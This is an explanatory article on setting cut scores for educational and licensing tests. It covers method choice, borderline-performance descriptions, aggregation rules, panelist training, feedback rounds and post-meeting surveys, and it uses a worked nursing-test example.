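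When a panel includes both teachers and non-teachers, the practical question is whether the public members raise or lower the cut score. In 2018 the NAEP committee was still asking how the backgrounds of such members had affected their participation in earlier panels, and a staff member agreed to search the records. Under the policy it adopted that November, the Board should examine consistency across types of panelist, among other evidence. To produce that evidence, the organisers have to record the panelist's group with each rating, from the first round onwards.

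## Justifying the method and describing borderline performance

After selecting a panel, an agency has to choose a method for setting the cut score. By 2004 there were more than fifty, according to Kaftandjieva (2004), in *Standard Setting*, a reference text for the Council of Europe. The choice matters because different methods often produce different cut scores. Kaftandjieva cites Richard Jaeger's review of 32 pairs of cut scores, each pair set on the same test by two methods. The higher cut score was on average 5.3 times the lower, but the ratios ranged from 1 to 42, so a few extreme pairs may account for much of that average. However, Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, cites a 1991 study of seven methods whose cut scores differed by no more than the ordinary margin of error in an examinee's score.

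### What panelists judge

Hambleton sorts the methods by the task they give panelists, who may judge items, examinees' work, profiles of scores, or the examinees themselves.

In the Angoff method, panelists judge test items one at a time. They also judge individual items in the bookmark method, but staff first print the items in order of difficulty, easiest first. Each panelist places a marker where a borderline examinee's chance of success drops below a set level, usually 67 per cent. In the body-of-work method, panelists read whole sets of examinees' answers and sort them into the performance categories. In profile methods, panelists see the scores on several parts of a test, perhaps 4 for writing and 2 for listening, and choose the category that fits. In the contrasting-groups method, people who know the examinees, such as their teachers, judge which of them are qualified. Staff then look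 for the test score at which the qualified begin to outnumber the unqualified.

| Method | Suits | Needs | Common objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff | Tests made up of separate items | A judgment on every item for every cut score | Panelists may estimate borderline performance badly |
| Bookmark | Mixed item types and several cut scores | Item difficulties estimated from real answers | The result depends on the chosen chance of success |
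| Body of work | Essays and practical tasks | Readable copies of examinees' work | With mostly multiple-choice items, sorting becomes counting |
| Contrasting groups | Tests whose takers somebody knows well | Test scores and informed opinions of the same people | Opinions may reflect punctuality or handwriting |

A rationale has to connect these properties to the test in question. The time available often determines the choice of method. For a 40-item test with three cut scores and two rounds, each Angoff panelist makes 240 estimates, while a bookmark panelist places six markers. Hambleton notes that certification programmes in the IT industry may have only a few hours for the whole exercise.

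The rationale also has to cover settings within the method. In the Rasch model, a simple statistical model that many bookmark studies use, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the examinee's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

θ equals b + 0.71 when P is 0.67 and b when P is 0.50, so the same marker on the same item gives a cut score 0.71 units lower on the ability scale when the organisers choose 0.50. Panelists working with 0.50 should place their markers further into the booklet, which would offset the difference, but Cizek and colleagues leave open whether panelists can use one value more effectively than another. Lin (2006), in *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards*, also treats the choice as unresolved. An agency that uses the bookmark method should state which value it chose and why.

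The rationale should also include known criticisms and the agency's answer to them. Ricker quotes the specialist Ronald Berk, who called picturing a group of borderline examinees a "nearly impossible cognitive task". In one 1999 study, judges' estimates differed from borderline examinees' actual results by an average of only 0.03 per item, but in other studies judges did poorly. Some errors on single items cancel out when the estimates are added to produce the cut score, so they do less harm than one might expect.

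Some agencies simplify the task by asking judges only whether one borderline examinee would get the item right, yes or no. In one comparison, this gave practically the same cut score as percentage estimates. In another, judges found it easier, but their cut scores were less stable between rounds and moved more when they saw performance data. An agency that adopts the yes/no version because it is easier should mention these drawbacks.

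### Two rationales for one test

Suppose a nursing board is introducing a test of dose calculation. A weak rationale might read:

> The board used the modified Angoff method, which is well established and widely accepted in professional licensing.

This would fit almost any licensing test, so it gives a reader nothing to check. A strong rationale might read:

> *2 March.* The panel meets in seven weeks to recommend one cut score for a test of 40 multiple-choice items. The board must announce the cut score before the first sitting in June. No candidate has taken the test, so staff cannot order the items by difficulty for the bookmark method or compare the scores of contrasting groups. The board rejected the body-of-work method because a multiple-choice answer sheet shows little beyond the number of correct answers. It chose the Angoff method with two rounds of percentage estimates, which its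 last panel completed in a day. Because critics doubt that panelists can estimate borderline performance, the panelists will practise first, and after June the board will publish a comparison of their estimates with candidates' results.

A critic could object that the board should have tried the items on two hundred student nurses in the spring, which would have made the other methods possible. That may be a good objection, and the critic can raise it only because the board stated which methods it rejected and why.

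When a choice of method is justified matters as much as the reasons given for it. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011), in *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy*, describe a case adapted from a real school district, where teachers used three methods on one mathematics test. To reach Level 2, the second-lowest of four levels, pupils needed 34 per cent of the marks under a yes/no Angoff method and 48 per cent under contrasting groups. The Angoff cut scores would have put 2 per cent of pupils in the bottom level and 8 per cent in the top one, compared with 12 per cent and 42 per cent under contrasting groups. After seeing both sets of results, the district could have written a respectable rationale for whichever it preferred.

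Jaeger recommended using several methods and considering all the results, which leaves the agency to decide how much weight to give each one. Some specialists suggest fixing the weights beforehand. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl object that nobody knows how well a method will work until the panel has used it. They would set the weights afterwards, using fifteen criteria such as whether the panelists were properly trained. Their objection is fair, but by then everyone may know which cut score each set of weights would produce. An agency could avoid this problem by fixing the criteria in advance and asking someone who has not seen the cut scores to judge how well each method met them.

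### Trying the method out

A method that suits the test can still go wrong in practice. In the first attempt to set cut scores for NAEP, the organisers misjudged how long the steps would take and had to recall 60 panelists from around the country for a second meeting. Hambleton's own trial had cramped desks and unreadable photocopies. Examinees often write in light pencil, which copies badly.

A field test catches such problems if it is timed and uses the real materials and people similar to the panelists. It should also include the clerical work. Hambleton describes staff falling behind as they typed in ratings, scanners breaking down, and booklet codes with more digits than needed, which make copying errors more likely. New methods may need several trials. Barbara Plake and Hambleton ran three for two new methods and used what they learned from each to improve the next. Earlier experience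 with a method reduces the need for trials, though new training materials still need one.

A trial also produces a trial cut score. If the organisers then change the method, an outsider may wonder whether they did so to fix a fault or because they disliked the score. The organisers can answer that question by keeping a log of each change and the problem that prompted it.

### From a category to its borderline

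Panelists cannot estimate how a borderline examinee would perform until someone has described one. The starting point is a performance level description, a written account of what examinees in a category know and can do. A label such as "proficient" is not enough on its own. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 aimed to make every American pupil proficient but did not define the word. According to the non-profit Center for Assessment (2021), this led to 52 definitions and little comparability.

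Policymakers usually name the levels and define them in general terms, and then people who know the subject and the pupils add detail. In *Assessment Policy Definitions*, the Illinois State Board of Education invited public comment on its general definitions, which would then guide the educators writing the full descriptions. According to the New York State Education Department's *math performance level descriptions*, panels of teachers, administrators, specialists and university staff wrote the first drafts, which other educators and assessment experts revised.

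Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, calculate that three performance levels in two subjects across six grades require 36 descriptions. They accept that the same people may write the descriptions and set the cut scores, given enough time for both. Cizek and colleagues prefer that a separate committee write the descriptions and that the policymaking body approve them before the panel meets. Separating the two tasks keeps panelists from quietly redefining a level to fit the cut score they have in mind.

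Descriptions can be too vague or too detailed. In a Pennsylvania example that Hambleton reproduces, novice pupils show "minimal" understanding, apprentices "partial" and proficient pupils "general". Two panelists could agree on every word and still picture different levels of understanding. But if a description lists skills in detail and the test classifies pupils by total score, many pupils will lack some skills listed for their level and have others listed for the level above. Cizek and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem.

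To set a cut score, panelists need the point where the best basic pupil becomes indistinguishable from the weakest proficient one. Zieky and Perie point out that the average member of a category does not help, so even a good description of the category is not enough. In NAEP's fourth-grade reading descriptions, basic pupils make fairly obvious connections between a text and their own experience, while proficient pupils draw inferences and conclusions and make clear how these follow from the text. A borderline pupil might be described as usually drawing the right inference when the evidence is in one paragraph, but often failing when it is spread over a page.

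Without a description of borderline performance, panelists can set the cut score too high. If a borderline pupil has a 60 per cent chance of answering each item correctly, but panelists picture an average proficient pupil with a 75 per cent chance, the cut score on a 40-item test comes out at 30 instead of 24.

The cut score may also depend on what the writers base their descriptions on. In 1998 Craig Mills and Jaeger published the first set of steps for writing descriptions based on the test rather than in generic terms. They found some evidence that test-based descriptions lead to lower cut scores. This may be because generic wording lets panelists expect things that the test does not require. Hambleton wanted other researchers to replicate the finding and then study which kind of description gives more valid cut scores, since a lower cut score is not necessarily a worse one.

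### Before or after the judgments

Specialists have long disagreed about when to write the descriptions. Michaels, Egan and colleagues (2018) describe both positions in *Reporting Achievement Level Descriptors for the National Assessment of Educational Progress*. Marianne Perie argued that the descriptions should guide the panel, so changing them afterwards changes the standard. Donald Ross Green and Daniel Lewis would write them after the cut scores are set, so that they report what pupils at each level did on the test. Early bookmark studies often followed that order, on the view that panelists understand the levels best once they have worked through the items, but the method does not require it. Cizek and colleagues describe a bookmark study of a state reading test in which twenty panelists worked from detailed descriptions written in advance.

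Some evidence supports writing the descriptions after the cut scores are set. A 2005 study by Ricardo Mercado and Karla Egan found that descriptions written beforehand did not match those based on the final cut scores. Parents who read the earlier version could get a false idea of what their child can do. But descriptions based on one test form may not fit the next, and panelists who work without descriptions share only a label and a general definition. The Center for Assessment's *Establishing Performance Standards for EES EH2015* (2023) states that people must have a good understanding of the descriptions before anyone sets a cut score.

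Mercado and Egan proposed guiding the panel with descriptions of what pupils should be able to do, then adjusting them afterwards to show what pupils can do. Michaels and colleagues adopt a scheme with separate documents, a "target" description of the borderline for the panel and a "reporting" description for the public. This settles most of the dispute if the agency keeps the version its panelists used. If it publishes only the revised text, the panel will appear to have applied a standard it never saw.

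### Fixing the arithmetic in advance

The last decision before the panel meets is how staff will combine the judgments into one cut score. Suppose nine panelists rate the nursing board's 40-item test and arrive at individual cut scores of 27, 28, 28, 29, 29, 30, 34, 36 and 38. A candidate must reach the final cut score to pass.

| Rule | Result | Lowest passing mark | Candidate with 30 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
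| Mean | 31.0 | 31 | Fails |
| Median | 29.0 | 29 | Passes |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 30.6 | 31 | Fails |
| Mean without the panelist at 38 | 30.1 | 31 | Fails |
| Mean, lowered by one standard error | 29.7 | 30 | Passes |

Each rule is defensible. The mean uses every judgment, but one extreme panelist can shift it. Extreme ratings have little effect on the median, and Hambleton says it may be preferable for small panels or lopsided ratings. But it discards information. If the three strictest panelists were the hospital pharmacists, the median would be the same whether they had said 34 or 40. The trimmed mean, which drops an equal number of scores from each end, is a compromise. Zieky and Perie advise telling panelists about the trimming before calculating the cut score, because those with the highest and lowest standards may otherwise suspect discrimination.

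Dropping an individual panelist is more contentious. Kaftandjieva would give less weight to judges whose ratings conflict with the data on item difficulty, arguing that they have misunderstood the task and that fairness to examinees comes first. This risks discounting panelists with unusual but considered views, who look much the same in the statistics as confused ones. An agency that wants the power to exclude panelists should define the criterion beforehand and apply it without looking at how each exclusion changes the cut score.

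Agencies also adjust the final cut score, most often by lowering it by one, two or three standard errors to give examinees the benefit of the doubt. Fewer examinees then fail undeservedly, but more pass undeservedly. Zieky and Perie give airline pilots as an example where wrongly passing someone is clearly worse than wrongly failing them, and a board that licenses nurses to calculate doses might raise its cut score for the same reason. The agency should also state which standard error its rule uses, since the uncertainty in the panel's average differs from the uncertainty in a candidate's score.

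If the nursing board chooses among these rules after seeing the nine numbers, it is in effect choosing the cut score. A board can do this in good faith, because worry about a shortage of nurses may make the case for the median more persuasive. The board cannot know in advance whether the ratings will be lopsided, but it can write a conditional rule, such as using the mean unless it differs from the median by more than one mark, in which case the median applies. Here they differ by two marks, so the cut score would be 29 and the candidate with 30 would pass.

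## Training panelists and running the rounds

By the time the panelists arrive, the agency has chosen the method, written the description of borderline performance and decided how to calculate the cut score. Most panelists are new to all of this. Few people, even excellent nurses or teachers, have ever had to estimate how many out of a hundred barely competent colleagues would answer a question correctly. Hambleton lists nine elements of effective training, and the time they take depends on the test as well as the method. In one study that used a profile method, panelists found the judgments easy but needed two or three days to understand the complex assessments behind the profiles.

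### From the purpose of the test to practice ratings

Training starts with the purpose of the test and the use of its scores, both of which can affect where panelists set the cut score. A facilitator can check that panelists understand both by asking what happens to a candidate who falls one mark short. Panelists also need to know that the adopting body may change their recommendation, for example to keep performance levels consistent across school grades.

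Next, the panelists take some or all of the test under conditions close to the real ones. Hambleton remarks that a test always seems harder without the answer key, and that organisers assume the experience makes panelists more realistic. When Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 items before rating them, the judges gave significantly lower ratings to the items they had got wrong. This is a useful correction if an item is harder than it looks. But a hospital pharmacist may miss a question about ward routine that almost every new nurse would get right, and should not lower the rating for that reason. Facilitators should ask panelists to work out why they missed an item before they rate it.

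The panelists then go through the answer key and the scoring rules. They need to consider time limits, wrong options that are nearly right, and guessing. Guessing alone can move a cut score by several marks. Suppose a borderline nurse can work out 60 per cent of the items on a 40-item test and guesses the rest, which have four options each. The nurse can expect 24 marks from knowledge and 4 from luck. A panelist who forgets about guessing would therefore put the cut score at 24 instead of 28.

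Panelists then study the description of the borderline examinee. According to *Angoff anchor statements*, judges usually get only a brief instruction, such as being told to imagine how a minimally acceptable candidate would perform. Novaković (2008), in *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, describes a fuller briefing at OCR, a British examination board. The chair defined a borderline candidate as someone who would pass on a good day and fail on a bad one, and suggested that judges think of students they had taught. Novaković notes that thinking of former students makes the task easier but may increase the variation between judges, because they have taught different students. Panelists can limit this variation by checking the students they have in mind against the written description.

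The facilitator then rates a sample item aloud. The item might ask how many millilitres of a medicine contain 250 mg of a drug, if 5 ml contain 100 mg. The facilitator could reason that borderline nurses usually set up such calculations correctly and that this one needs no conversion of units, but that some will get the decimal wrong in the answer, 12.5. The facilitator might therefore estimate that about 80 out of 100 borderline nurses would answer correctly. The item should not be on the real test, because panelists may copy the 80. If a second person then rates the same item at 65 and gives good reasons, panelists can see that 80 was not the one correct rating.

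Finally, the panelists rate practice items that range from easy to hard and compare their results, so that they learn the task before they rate the real test. *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* describes a panel that rated two mock versions of the Korean nursing licensing examination. In the first round on the first exam, 36 items had ratings with a standard deviation above 20 points, compared with only 3 items in the first round on the second exam. The second exam may have been easier to agree on, but such a large drop suggests that much of the early disagreement came from unfamiliarity with the task.

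### "Should" and "would"

*Standard Setting Panelist Cognition* (Katz, 2019), an ETS research memorandum, reviews several studies of what panelists understand. In one, McGinty (2005) took notes during panelists' discussions and identified the difficulties they mentioned most often. Panelists seemed particularly confused about the policy side of standard setting and about how to apply their own expertise. The performance standard settles the policy question of what successful candidates should be able to do, while an Angoff rating is a prediction of how a borderline candidate would do on a particular item.

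Panelists who estimate how many borderline candidates should answer an item correctly, rather than how many would, will usually set the cut score too high. Suppose ten of the 40 items concern dangerous dosing errors, and a panelist expects 75 out of a hundred borderline nurses to answer each of them correctly. Entering 100 instead, because every nurse should know the answer, raises that panelist's cut score by 2.5 marks. The OCR chair explicitly told judges to estimate whether candidates would get a question right, not whether they ought to. A panelist who thinks the standard for dangerous errors is too low may have a good point, but should raise it as a comment on the performance standard for the adopting body to consider.

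Skorupski and Hambleton (2005), in *What are panelists thinking when they participate in standard-setting studies?*, gave panelists questionnaires at set points during a standard-setting study to track their confidence, their understanding of the process and the performance descriptions, and the influence of other people's ratings and of item difficulty data. After the second round, panelists also described their strategies. According to Katz, the panelists' understanding evolved during the study. First-round ratings may therefore come from people who do not yet fully understand the task, which is a reason to allow a second round. Questionnaires during the study can also catch confusion that panelists would have forgotten by the end.

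Panelists may also consider things the organisers never mentioned. In another 2005 study, Ferdous and Plake held focus groups and compared panelists who had set high, medium and low cut scores. All of them said they had considered the performance descriptions, but those with the lowest cut scores had also considered the testing requirements of the No Child Left Behind Act. Panelists may also neglect essential information. Pitoniak (2002), in *Investigation of two standard setting methods for a licensure examination*, tested a method in which accountants rated profiles of candidates' answers. The accountants said they had made little use of the complete profiles, although these were central to the method.

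Katz objects that panelists can report only the mental steps they are aware of, and proposes a model based on research into how people estimate probabilities. In this model, a panelist breaks both the item and the borderline examinee into skills and levels, such as "calculation" at the level of "simple, with whole numbers". The panelist may then compare the two lists directly, or remember similar students attempting similar problems and estimate how many succeeded. A teacher who recalls twenty such attempts, thirteen of them successful, would enter 65.

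In laboratory experiments by Nilsson and colleagues, a model based on remembered examples predicted people's judgments better than four other models. Katz has not tested the model on standard-setting panels, so the following advice for trainers is tentative. Panelists should discuss what makes items hard, and the description of the borderline examinee should state the level of each skill. Trainers should also warn panelists that people tend to give concrete examples more weight than information that is only implied. If the description gives an example about fractions but barely mentions decimals, panelists may neglect decimals.

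### Checking that each panelist is ready

After training, panelists commonly fill in a survey about whether they found the instruction adequate. These surveys are useful, but a panelist who has misunderstood the task may still feel ready.

In *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges* (Peabody, 2014), doctors took a web-based training session of 30 to 45 minutes and then rated 120 items from a medical certification examination online, on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 49 who submitted ratings, five occasionally used a scale of 0 to 10 by mistake, and a sixth used it for every item. Peabody multiplied the occasional mistaken ratings by ten and dropped the sixth doctor's ratings. There was no fixed rule for how many mistakes were too many, although judges with more than ten were typically excluded. Checking a few practice items before the real ratings began would probably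 have caught the problem.

A better readiness check asks panelists to show that they can do the task. The nursing board could ask each panelist three questions:

- You believe that every nurse should get this item right, but you expect 40 out of a hundred borderline nurses to miss it. What do you enter? (60)
- A borderline nurse has no idea how to answer an item with four equally attractive options. What do you enter? (25)
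- What can the board do with the panel's cut score? (Adopt it, change it or reject it.)

Staff can then check whether the panelist used the scale correctly on the practice items and rated harder items lower. They can also ask the panelist to explain two of the ratings, and should file the answers with the panelist's code and the time.

Katz's account of ETS meetings includes the survey but no step for a panelist who is not ready, so an agency has to write its own rule. A reasonable rule is to keep the panelist out of the first round while a facilitator privately reviews the misunderstood point and provides new practice items. If the panelist passes the second check, the record should show both attempts. Otherwise, a reserve from the same group takes the seat, or the panel continues with one fewer member and the technical report gives the reason. The original panelist may stay as an observer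 but should not rate items or join the discussion.

The organisers must decide whether a panelist is ready to start before they see any of the panelist's real ratings, and should never base the decision on how strict the practice ratings were. A panelist who gives low ratings is ready if they can explain them in terms of borderline nurses, but a panelist who is thinking of good nurses is not ready, even if their ratings match the panel's average.

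### First ratings and feedback

In the first round, panelists rate every item alone, without seeing performance data or anyone else's ratings. Staff should lock and save these ratings, because they are the only record of what each panelist thought before the others had any influence. OCR's judges made their first estimates at home, which prevented them from conferring. But the chair did not explain the method until the meeting, and two of the seven judges had never used it.

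Feedback on agreement shows panelists where their ratings differ. Under the guidelines of Britain's Faculty of Forensic and Legal Medicine (FFLM, 2020), staff highlight every question on which examiners' ratings diverge by 0.30 or more, which focuses discussion on the items that need it most. The guidelines also advise keeping notes on the contentious questions. Feedback can also cover a panelist's internal consistency, such as when someone expects borderline examinees to do better on hard items than on easy ones. Hambleton would let panelists revise or explain such ratings but would rarely require a change. Experts have often recommended this kind of feedback, but researchers have rarely tested it in experiments, as *The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure* reports.

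Many agencies also give panelists data on item difficulty. Rogers and Ricker (2006) explain in *Establishing Performance Standards and Setting Cut-Scores* that, without these data, a panel may set an unrealistically high cut score for a test of minimum competence if only 30 to 50 per cent of examinees answer each item correctly.

The simplest figure to give panelists is the percentage of all examinees who answered an item correctly, but panelists have to judge borderline examinees, who may do better or worse. In Novaković's study, 117 students averaged 16 marks on a 28-item test, and the pass mark calculated from earlier results was 18. Judges who copied the percentages for all students would have set a cut score two marks below that pass mark.

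Peabody's judges instead saw the percentage of examinees at the current cut score who should answer each item correctly, calculated with the Rasch formula. These figures describe the right group, but they depend on the current cut score. Suppose three items have difficulties one unit below, equal to, and one unit above the ability of an examinee at that score. The percentages are then 73, 50 and 27, so the examinee would be expected to earn 1.5 marks on the three items. A panelist who copied the figures for the whole test would therefore recommend the current cut score, whether or not it was appropriate.

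Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges’ Cut Scores*, compared ratings before and after 18 panels saw examinee performance data for three medical licensing examinations. The cut score changed significantly in every panel, and the spread among panelists generally fell. For most panels, the new cut score would have changed the failure rate more than trivially.

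In an earlier dissertation that also covered 18 panels, *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, Margolis (2011) found that cut scores did not change in a consistent direction and inferred that judges were not simply aligning their ratings with the data. This inference is weak because cut scores would also have changed in both directions if every judge had copied the data, with panels that started above the data coming down and panels that started below going up.

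### Altered performance data

When performance data are correct, judges who weigh them carefully and judges who follow them blindly may change their ratings in the same way. To tell the two apart, Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) gave judges for a medical licensing examination accurate data on some items and altered data on others in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*.

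In the first of two studies Peabody describes, the researchers randomly raised or lowered the expected success rate of borderline examinees by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 standard deviations on about half the items. The judges saw the altered results as success rates for each tenth of the examinees, ranked by score, together with data on the answer options. These changes turned out to be relatively small, so for half the items, the second study substituted the complete results of another item.

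In both studies, the judges substantially changed their ratings whether or not the data were accurate. According to Peabody, they relied on the data over their own expectations when the two conflicted. For example, if a judge expected 80 of 100 borderline candidates to succeed on an item, but the data came from a much harder item, the judge would tend to lower the rating.

The judges' response was understandable, since they had little reason to distrust the organisers' figures, but it means an agency cannot count on panelists to notice errors in its data. If staff attach results to the wrong items, the panel may carry the mistake into its ratings. Random errors will partly cancel out in the total, as the increases and decreases in the first study would tend to do. Data from an unusually able group would be more damaging, because they could raise the ratings on nearly every item.

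Warning panelists that some of their data are false can make them more cautious without helping them recognise the false data. Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013), in *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, told three panels that some of their data were false, but not which. These judges relied on the data less than judges in similar studies had, but the accuracy of the data did not appear to make much difference to how far they changed their ratings.

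Larger errors may be easier to spot. Peabody reports an accident in which 46 doctors saw reversed percentages for all 120 items, so that 90 became 10. Their average rating did not change significantly, and Peabody concludes that most of them ignored the feedback almost entirely. "Almost entirely" is too strong, because the correlation between ratings and the false percentages rose by at least 0.1 for 36 of the 46 doctors, and six ended with correlations between 0.65 and 0.94. The doctors had no colleagues to consult, and the first item showed 7 per cent instead of 93, which may have made them suspicious from the start.

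An agency that uses performance data should have a second person check the data against the original results before the meeting. It should also report the cut score from each round so that readers can see how much it changed after the panelists saw the data.

### What discussion adds

The main argument for discussion is that panelists can correct one another's mistakes, such as reading micrograms as milligrams or not knowing that nursing schools have stopped teaching a certain formula. Hambleton has also found that panelists feel more confident in the cut score after discussion and feedback, and that cut scores sometimes shift significantly when the feedback surprises them. Even a small shift can change whether candidates near the cut score pass.

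Critics reply that discussion mainly produces consensus, and that some panelists will move towards a colleague's view because the colleague is senior or persuasive. Jaeger and Mills expected cut scores to be more stable if panelists spent that time rating more examinee work instead.

Studies that separate discussion from data give the critics some support. Research cited in *Insights into the Angoff method* found that discussion without test results narrowed the range of estimates but did not bring them closer to examinees' actual performance. Peabody describes two studies, from 2002 and 2009, in which judges agreed more after discussion, but their ratings did not match item difficulty any better until they saw data.

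Novaković compared the two conditions with the same seven judges, all experts in exercise and fitness. They discussed a 27-item test and revised their estimates. An hour later they did the same for a 28-item test, but this time also saw the percentage of all students who had answered each item correctly.

| | Discussion only | Discussion and data |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of estimates each judge changed | 5.1 | 11.3 |
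| Correlation with borderline students' results, before and after | 0.23, then 0.19 | 0.60, then 0.79 |
| Panel's pass mark, before and after | 21, then 21 | 20, then 19 |
| Pass mark calculated from earlier results | 18 | 18 |

The correlations show how well the judges ranked the items from easy to hard for borderline students. The ranking improved only when the discussion included data. But this was one small panel, and it ranked the second test much better from the start. The 46 borderline students on that test were also among the 117 whose results the judges saw, so some improvement was almost inevitable. The pass mark fell by only one, despite all the changes to individual items.

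Nobody has taken the nursing board's test yet, so its panelists can only hold their discussion without data. The board can reasonably hope that the discussion will clear up misreadings and expose faulty items, but it should not present the narrower range of ratings as evidence that the panel now predicts nurses' performance better.

A record of why panelists changed their ratings can help a reader tell correction from conformity. If a panelist raises a rating from 40 to 75 and notes "misread the units", the reason is clear. A reviewer may wonder about conformity when a panelist gives no reason for moving from 40 to 60 right after the head of department mentions 70. OCR's chair asked judges to say only whether their estimates were high or low, to limit the influence of more vocal judges.

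The panelists then rate the items again, individually. The facilitator should tell them that they may keep all their first ratings. Two rounds are typical, although some NAEP panels have had five.

### Impact data and the final ratings

Many panels see impact data before the last round. In Hambleton's example, 7.0 per cent of examinees would be Advanced, 33.2 per cent Proficient, 42.5 per cent Basic and 17.3 per cent Below Basic. If 80 per cent were Below Basic instead, the panelists might decide that this could not be right, given what else they knew about the examinees.

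Supporters of impact data see this as a test of realism. If experienced teachers set a cut score that would fail four-fifths of pupils, they may have misjudged what borderline pupils can do, and they are well placed to find the mistake. Critics object that panelists may choose the pass rate they want and adjust their ratings to produce it. The cut score would then reflect how many examinees the panel wanted to pass, but the agency would still present it as a judgment about skills. Rogers and Ricker warn that discussion and impact data both tend to pull "what should be" towards "what is". That may suit a panel trying to predict performance, but it undermines a standard meant to make schools improve.

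The influence of pass-rate data depends on when panelists see them. Panelists who see the pass rate early may never form their own view, while those who see it late may ignore it, because after two or three days of work they often trust the process and feel that a change would be "playing with the numbers". The usual compromise is to show the pass rate after panelists have revised their judgments at least once, and then allow a final round.

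Leaving the pass rate to the board, as many policymakers prefer, makes it clearer who made which decision, but the board then has to interpret a surprising result without the people who examined every item. An agency can get much of the benefit of both withholding impact data from the panel and showing it by saving the panel's cut score before sharing the data. It should then ask anyone who changes a rating to explain the change in terms of the items or the description of the borderline examinee. "Too many would fail" is a reason for the board to consider, but it is not a prediction about an item. The board should receive the cut scores from before and after the panel saw the data.

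In the final round, panelists again rate individually, and staff apply the rule the agency fixed beforehand. Some panels instead reach the final cut score by consensus. The individual ratings from the previous round then matter more, because the consensus figure does not show who disagreed.

### The facilitator and the script

Facilitators influence ratings through small choices, such as whom they call on first and how long they spend on an item. Asking "Does anyone else find 85 rather high?" invites panelists to lower their ratings, while asking "What would a borderline nurse find difficult here?" leaves the direction open. Differences between institutions can influence ratings just as much. *Exploring differences in individual and group judgements* reports observations and interviews at British medical schools that had set low, medium or high standards on the same questions. Procedures,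 panel members and atmosphere made each school's setting distinctive, and judges had different, sometimes contradictory, ideas of a minimally competent student.

The choice of facilitator matters too. The Faculty of Forensic and Legal Medicine allows its chief examiner to chair the meeting. A chief examiner knows the examination well, but the arrangement conflicts with Morgan's advice if any panelists report to them at work.

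When a panel works in several rooms, each with its own facilitator, differences in instructions can look like differences between panelists. Suppose one facilitator tells panelists to allow for guessing and another tells them to ignore it. In the earlier example, the first group would arrive at 28 marks and the second at 24, even if all the panelists agreed about what borderline nurses know. Hambleton therefore wants facilitators to train together and to standardise their pacing, the order in which they present information, and their answers to common questions.

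A script is the simplest way to keep instructions consistent across rooms. It should give the exact instructions for each round, the time allowed, and agreed answers to questions such as how to handle guessing or a flawed scoring rule. Facilitators still need to respond to what panelists say, so the script should list neutral prompts and tell facilitators to note any unscripted advice they give. If panelists in one room ask a question the script does not cover, the lead facilitator can send the same answer to every room.

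A misleading sentence in a shared script will affect every room in the same way, so the rooms may agree closely on a cut score that is four marks too low. Someone outside the team should therefore read the script before the meeting, and the field test should use it word for word.

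## What panelists are asked afterwards, and what their answers show

Agencies use evaluation surveys to ask panelists about things that rating sheets don't record, such as whether the facilitator rushed them or whether they could picture a borderline examinee. According to Katz, panelists commonly fill in a second survey after recommending the cut score, in addition to the one after training.

### A sample form

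Hambleton reproduces a seventeen-question form for panelists to complete at the end of a meeting. The form is designed for a grade 8 science test whose panelists sort pupils' booklets into four performance levels, but an agency could adapt most of it to another method.

| Questions | Subject | What the answers could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success of six components, from the introduction to the group discussions | Which session went wrong |
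| 2 | Adequacy of the definition of each level, from 1 to 5 | A level that panelists could not picture, which puts the cut scores next to it in doubt |
| 3, 4 | Adequacy and length of training | Panelists who started rating before they were ready |
| 5 | Importance of seven factors in the judgments | Reliance on colleagues or habit instead of the descriptions |
| 6, 7 | Time for the first classifications and for discussion | Rushed judgments |
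| 8–11 | Confidence in the classifications at each level | One weak cut score among several good ones |
| 12 | Confidence that the method will produce suitable standards | Doubts about the method itself |
| 13 | Suitability of the facilities | Practical problems, such as cramped desks |
| 14–17 | Open questions on strategy, influential problems, the use of multiple-choice items, and improvements | Errors that nobody thought to ask about |

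Question 5 may be the most useful. Panelists rate the importance of seven factors: the descriptions of the levels, the difficulty of the test, the quality of pupils' answers, their own classroom experience, their own first classifications, the panel discussions, and other panelists' first classifications. A panelist who rates other panelists' classifications as very important and the descriptions as only somewhat important has probably followed the group. Pitoniak learned from a similar question that the accountants had made little use of the candidate profiles. Only seven of the sixteen mentioned patterns of right and wrong answers.

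Answers to the open questions can show that a panelist misused the method. For example, a panelist who gives "more than 20 right answers means Proficient" as a strategy counted marks instead of judging the work.

Three of the form's four answers about the adequacy of training are versions of "adequate", so a panelist with mild doubts has to choose a favourable word. The form has no direct question about pressure to change a rating, and no question at all about whether the cut scores are too high or too low. Question 12 concerns what the method "will produce", so panelists can answer it without having seen the cut scores.

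### What anonymity costs

Panelists are told not to write their names on the form. A teacher may be more willing to call the training poor if the agency cannot trace the remark. But without names, the analyst can't compare each panelist's answers with their ratings. In Pitoniak's study, one accountant thought the panel had spent too much time relearning what a minimally competent accountant is, and another thought it hadn't focused on this enough. To keep the answers confidential, panelists were given different numbers in the survey and the rating tables, so a reader cannot check whether the second accountant's cut score was unusual.

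Survey answers can be linked to ratings without identifying the panelists. In *Examining Panelist Data from a Bilingual Standard Setting Study*, Rodeck, Chin and colleagues describe 39 educators who set cut scores for the English and French versions of a mathematics test. Each educator chose a private identification number and used it on both the rating forms and the survey, so the researchers could match the two without knowing who each panelist was. This protection is weaker on a small panel. If the ratings file records professions and only one pharmacist attended, that person can be identified despite the number, so someone outside the agency should hold the linked file.

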